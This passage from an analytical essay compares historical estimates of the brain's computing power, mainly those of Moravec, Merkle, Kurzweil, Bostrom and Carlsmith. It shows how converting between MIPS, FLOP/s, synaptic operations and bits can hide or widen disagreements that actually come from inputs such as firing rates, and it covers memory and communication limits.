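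The choice of unit affects only the number of operations counted per event. The number of synapses in a brain and the rate at which they carry signals are the same whether the estimate is in MIPS or FLOP/s.

### Two conversions worked through

Two new calculations, which none of these authors made, give an idea of how far a change of unit can move a figure.

The first conversion is from synaptic operations to FLOP or instructions. If a synaptic operation is a multiply-accumulate, it counts as 2 FLOP and takes seven instructions on the simple processor described at the start. Merkle's 10^16 synaptic operations per second would then be 2×10^16 FLOP/s, or 7×10^16 instructions per second. If a signal requires only an addition, the figure is 10^16 FLOP/s.

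Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second can be converted to FLOP/s by counting the floating-point operations in his 100-instruction edge detector. Suppose the program multiplies the brightness of 14 neighbouring points by 14 weights, adds up the products, and compares the total with a threshold. At seven instructions per point, the weighted sum takes 98 instructions, which leaves two for the comparison. Only 28 of the 100 instructions are floating-point operations, one multiplication and one addition for each point. On a processor that needs five instructions per point, 100 instructions cover 20 points, or 40 FLOP. Moravec's estimate would therefore be about 3×10^13 to 4×10^13 FLOP/s.

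Counting bits instead of signals changes an estimate by a similar factor. Bostrom assumed 5 bits per signal. Carlsmith cites a 2012 estimate by Martins and colleagues of 4.3×10^15 signals and 5.5×10^16 bits per second, or about 13 bits per signal.

Conversions like these typically change a figure by about tenfold or less. The 2008 comparison of MIPS with FLOP/s found a wider spread between real computers, of at least a hundredfold. In the 1998 peer commentary to which Hanson contributed, Moravec said that he used MIPS only as a convenient common notation and that his benchmark suites usually agreed to within a factor of two. But he was comparing ratings of general performance, which can agree well even if the machines differ greatly in floating-point speed.

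The tenfold limit also holds only if a synapse does little more than weigh a signal. Kurzweil's detailed estimate used 1,000 calculations per signal, and anyone who accepts that number would convert his 1999 figure to 2×10^19. This thousandfold difference in the conversion factor reflects a disagreement about neuroscience, not about what a FLOP is.

### Where the gaps come from

The next table lists the main gaps between the estimates and the source of each. "Method" means the choice between estimating how much computation a program needs and counting events in the brain, or the choice of how much detail to simulate. "Input" means a number used in the calculation, such as a firing rate.

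| Estimates compared | Gap | Main source | Effect of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's brain, 1988 and 1998 | 10 times | Input: ratio of brain to retina | None |
| Moravec's and Merkle's retinas | 10 times | Input: results per second | Conversion widens the gap about threefold in FLOP/s, or fivefold in instructions |
| Moravec, 1998, and Kurzweil, 1999 | 200 times | Method, and the firing rate | Conversion widens the gap about sevenfold |
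| Merkle's lowest and highest results | 10,000 times | Inputs and method | None, if both units are one addition |
| Kurzweil, 1999, and Bostrom, 1998 | 12.5 times, before rounding | Unit and inputs | Accounts for 5 of the 12.5 |
| Kurzweil, 1999, and his detailed estimate of 2005 | 500 times | Method: level of detail | One "calculation" became 1,000 |

People most often compare Moravec's figure with Kurzweil's. Both men assumed 10^11 neurons, so the 200-fold gap comes entirely from how much computation they assigned to each neuron. Moravec assigned 1,000 instructions per second, while Kurzweil assigned 1,000 connections with 200 signals per second each, or 200,000 calculations per second. If each signal takes seven instructions, Kurzweil's total is 1.4×10^17 instructions per second, 1,400 times Moravec's. The gap is also 1,400-fold if both figures are in FLOP/s and each signal is a multiply-accumulate.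 Treating instructions and calculations as equivalent therefore made the gap look seven times smaller than it was.

Kurzweil's firing rate could account for all of this gap. At Lennie's rates for the neocortex, 0.16 to 0.94 signals per second, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections would carry 1.6×10^13 to 9.4×10^13 signals per second. That is about 1.1×10^14 to 6.6×10^14 instructions per second, or one to seven times Moravec's figure. This does not confirm either estimate, because most of the brain's neurons are outside the neocortex and may fire at other rates, and Kurzweil's synapse count was at the low end of the usual range. Even if these inputs were exact, the number of signals in a brain need not equal the number of instructions in an efficient program that does the same job.

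Merkle's own results range from 10^12 to 10^16, and he suggested that this was partly because an analog add is more powerful than a synaptic operation. That would explain the whole range only if one analog add were worth 10,000 synaptic operations. Better inputs explain much of the range. Using 86 billion neurons instead of his minimum of 10 billion raises the lowest result about ninefold, and using Lennie's firing rates lowers the highest result 11- to 63-fold. The remaining gap of about 20- to 110-fold comes from the difference between estimating the operations a retina program needs and counting signals, or from errors in the other inputs.

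Bostrom's estimate is the clearest case of the unit making a difference. It assumes five times as many synapses as Kurzweil's 1999 figure, half the firing rate, and five bits per signal. Counting bits instead of signals therefore raises the estimate fivefold, as much as the higher synapse count does.

Estimates in the same unit can also disagree. Carlsmith also cites a 1958 estimate by the mathematician John von Neumann, who assumed 10^10 nerve cells at 14 bits per second each, for a total of about 10^11 bits per second. Bostrom's unrounded figure is also in bits per second and is almost two million times larger. Von Neumann counted the input to a whole cell, while Bostrom counted the signals at each of its 5,000 synapses.

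### What a FLOP/s label leaves out

A figure in FLOP/s could be the computing power needed to do the brain's job, a count of the brain's physical events, or the computing power needed to simulate those events. Moravec's figure is clearly the first kind. He rates the animals and machines in his chart by the "smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behavior", according to its caption. Merkle's synapse count and Kurzweil's 1999 figure are counts of events, and Kurzweil's 10^19 is the computing power needed for a simulation. These quantities could differ enormously for the same brain, as they do for the pocket calculator described earlier.

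Estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain vary widely even when they use the same unit. Sandberg and Bostrom worked in FLOP/s from the start, and their figures range from 10^15 for a model of groups of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants seemed to expect that a successful model would need a level of detail requiring between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, a ten-million-fold range.

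"Equivalent to the brain" also has several meanings. Carlsmith distinguishes the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any means, to do them in a brain-like way, and to do them with a system that engineers could realistically find. He puts other analogies between brains and computers in a fourth group. He is not entirely sure which meaning Moravec and Kurzweil intended, but sees some support for the first. Moravec's caption fits the first meaning, but Kurzweil's 1999 count is closer to the second because it assigns a calculation to every connection.

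The label also does not show whether a number is a requirement or a limit. Merkle's 2×10^15 and Bostrom's 10^17 are upper limits, while Moravec's 10^14 is an estimate that he thought could be too high or too low. In a column of FLOP/s figures, these three look like competing measurements of one quantity.

A speed rating may also apply to only one task. In the peer commentary, systems architect Dan Clemmensen guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's 256 chess evaluators, so a full set would add less than $6,000 to the price of a desktop computer. Since Moravec had rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, Clemmensen suggested that the hardware for human-level AI might already be available. But the same chips could have a much lower rating when programmed for another task.

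### Memory and communication

Neither MIPS nor FLOP/s measures how much a computer can store. Moravec pointed to four early Macintosh models that all ran at half a MIPS, while their memory grew from an eighth of a megabyte to four megabytes. Users found the first very fast and the last intolerably slow, because the extra memory let them run larger programs on the same processor.

Speed and memory can also vary separately in brain models. Sandberg and Bostrom put a network of simple firing neurons at 10^18 FLOP/s and 8,000 terabytes, and a detailed electrical model at 10^22 FLOP/s and 10,000 terabytes. The electrical model needs 10,000 times the speed but only 25% more memory.

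Bostrom considered memory in 1998 and concluded that speed would be the bottleneck. Computers had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, so a machine that could perform 10^17 operations per second would have about 10^17 bytes. He estimated that the brain has 5×10^14 synapses, which at one byte each would need only 1/200 of that memory. But his conclusion depends on his rate of 100 signals per second. At Lennie's rates, and with one operation per signal, a machine just fast enough for the brain would have only 16% to 94% of the memory it needed. Correcting the firing rate therefore greatly lowers the estimated speed requirement but doesn't change the memory requirement.

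A machine can lose most of its rated speed to communication. During a sabbatical in 1992, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a CM-2, a parallel computer with 4,096 small processors in a grid. The program repeatedly had to line up two different grids of data, and the delays in moving the data held it to about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his 20 MIPS desktop workstation. He wrote that other users in AI laboratories had the same experience and that the machines got very little use.

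Hardware trends may make this problem worse. In Sandberg and Bostrom's data, memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while memory access took 18.9 years to become ten times faster. Reading through a full memory therefore takes longer and longer. AI Impacts expects custom chips to speed up calculation much more than communication, which would make a machine's FLOP/s an even poorer guide to how well it could run a brain model.

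### What the common unit made possible

Comparing the brain with actual machines would have been much harder without FLOP/s. In 2020 Carlsmith could compare his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s with a V100 graphics processor, which performed about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost $10,000, and with the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which performed 4×10^17 FLOP/s and cost about $1 billion. The machines of that year covered the whole range, provided that their memory and communication were adequate. Making the same comparison in synaptic operations would have required measuring or guessing how many each machine could perform.

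Converting to FLOP/s also requires an estimate of how much computation each event takes. Merkle only had to multiply synapses by impulses, because he was counting the events themselves. Carlsmith had to assign a number of FLOP to each signal, which raised questions that the earlier counts did not address. For example, an impulse releases transmitter at a real synapse only some of the time. Carlsmith asked whether a model must reproduce this randomness and guessed that doing so would add little computation, since the probabilities seem to follow a simple pattern. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist he interviewed, thought it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways. A reader who shares De Schutter's doubt can raise the number of FLOP per signal without changing the rest of the estimate.

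Simply replacing "operations" with "FLOP/s" removes this benefit. Each event then counts as one FLOP by default, and the reader can't tell whether anyone considered that conversion.

### When a factor of ten matters

For forecasting, a factor of ten matters little if computers improve quickly. Bostrom calculated that a tenfold increase in the requirement would delay his upper date by only three to five years. Sandberg and Bostrom put the delay at about five years and concluded that "exact numbers are not necessary". In 1998, Sandberg thought MIPS was a poor way to compare very different systems, because the rating depends so much on the benchmark and the processor's design, but he expected brain estimates to be accurate only to an order of magnitude anyway.

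This argument is sound but limited. Someone unsure whether the brain needs 10^14 or 10^17 operations per second gains little from knowing that an instruction is equivalent to a third of a FLOP. Measuring firing rates or testing a better retina program would reduce the uncertainty far more.

But relabelling estimates as FLOP/s can also make them appear to agree when they don't, which can mislead even a reader who only cares about orders of magnitude. Carlsmith warns that the counting estimates share a basic approach, so none is a good guide if that approach is wrong. When every estimate is in FLOP/s, it is hard to tell which ones share an approach and which are independent.

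For example, Merkle's synapse count, Kurzweil's 1999 figure and his main 2005 figure convert to 10^16, 2×10^16 and 10^16 FLOP/s. They appear to agree within a factor of two, but they rest on very different inputs. Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil did in 1999, and Kurzweil assumed a firing rate twenty times as high. The 2005 figure comes from programs and doesn't depend on a firing rate. If Lennie's rates apply to the whole brain, Merkle's figure falls to between 1.6×10^14 and 9.4×10^14 and Kurzweil's 1999 figure to a tenth of that, while the 2005 figure stays at 10^16. The highest is then 100 to 600 times the lowest. Readers who saw the original units would have had a warning about Merkle's figure but not about Kurzweil's two, since he gave both in calculations per second.
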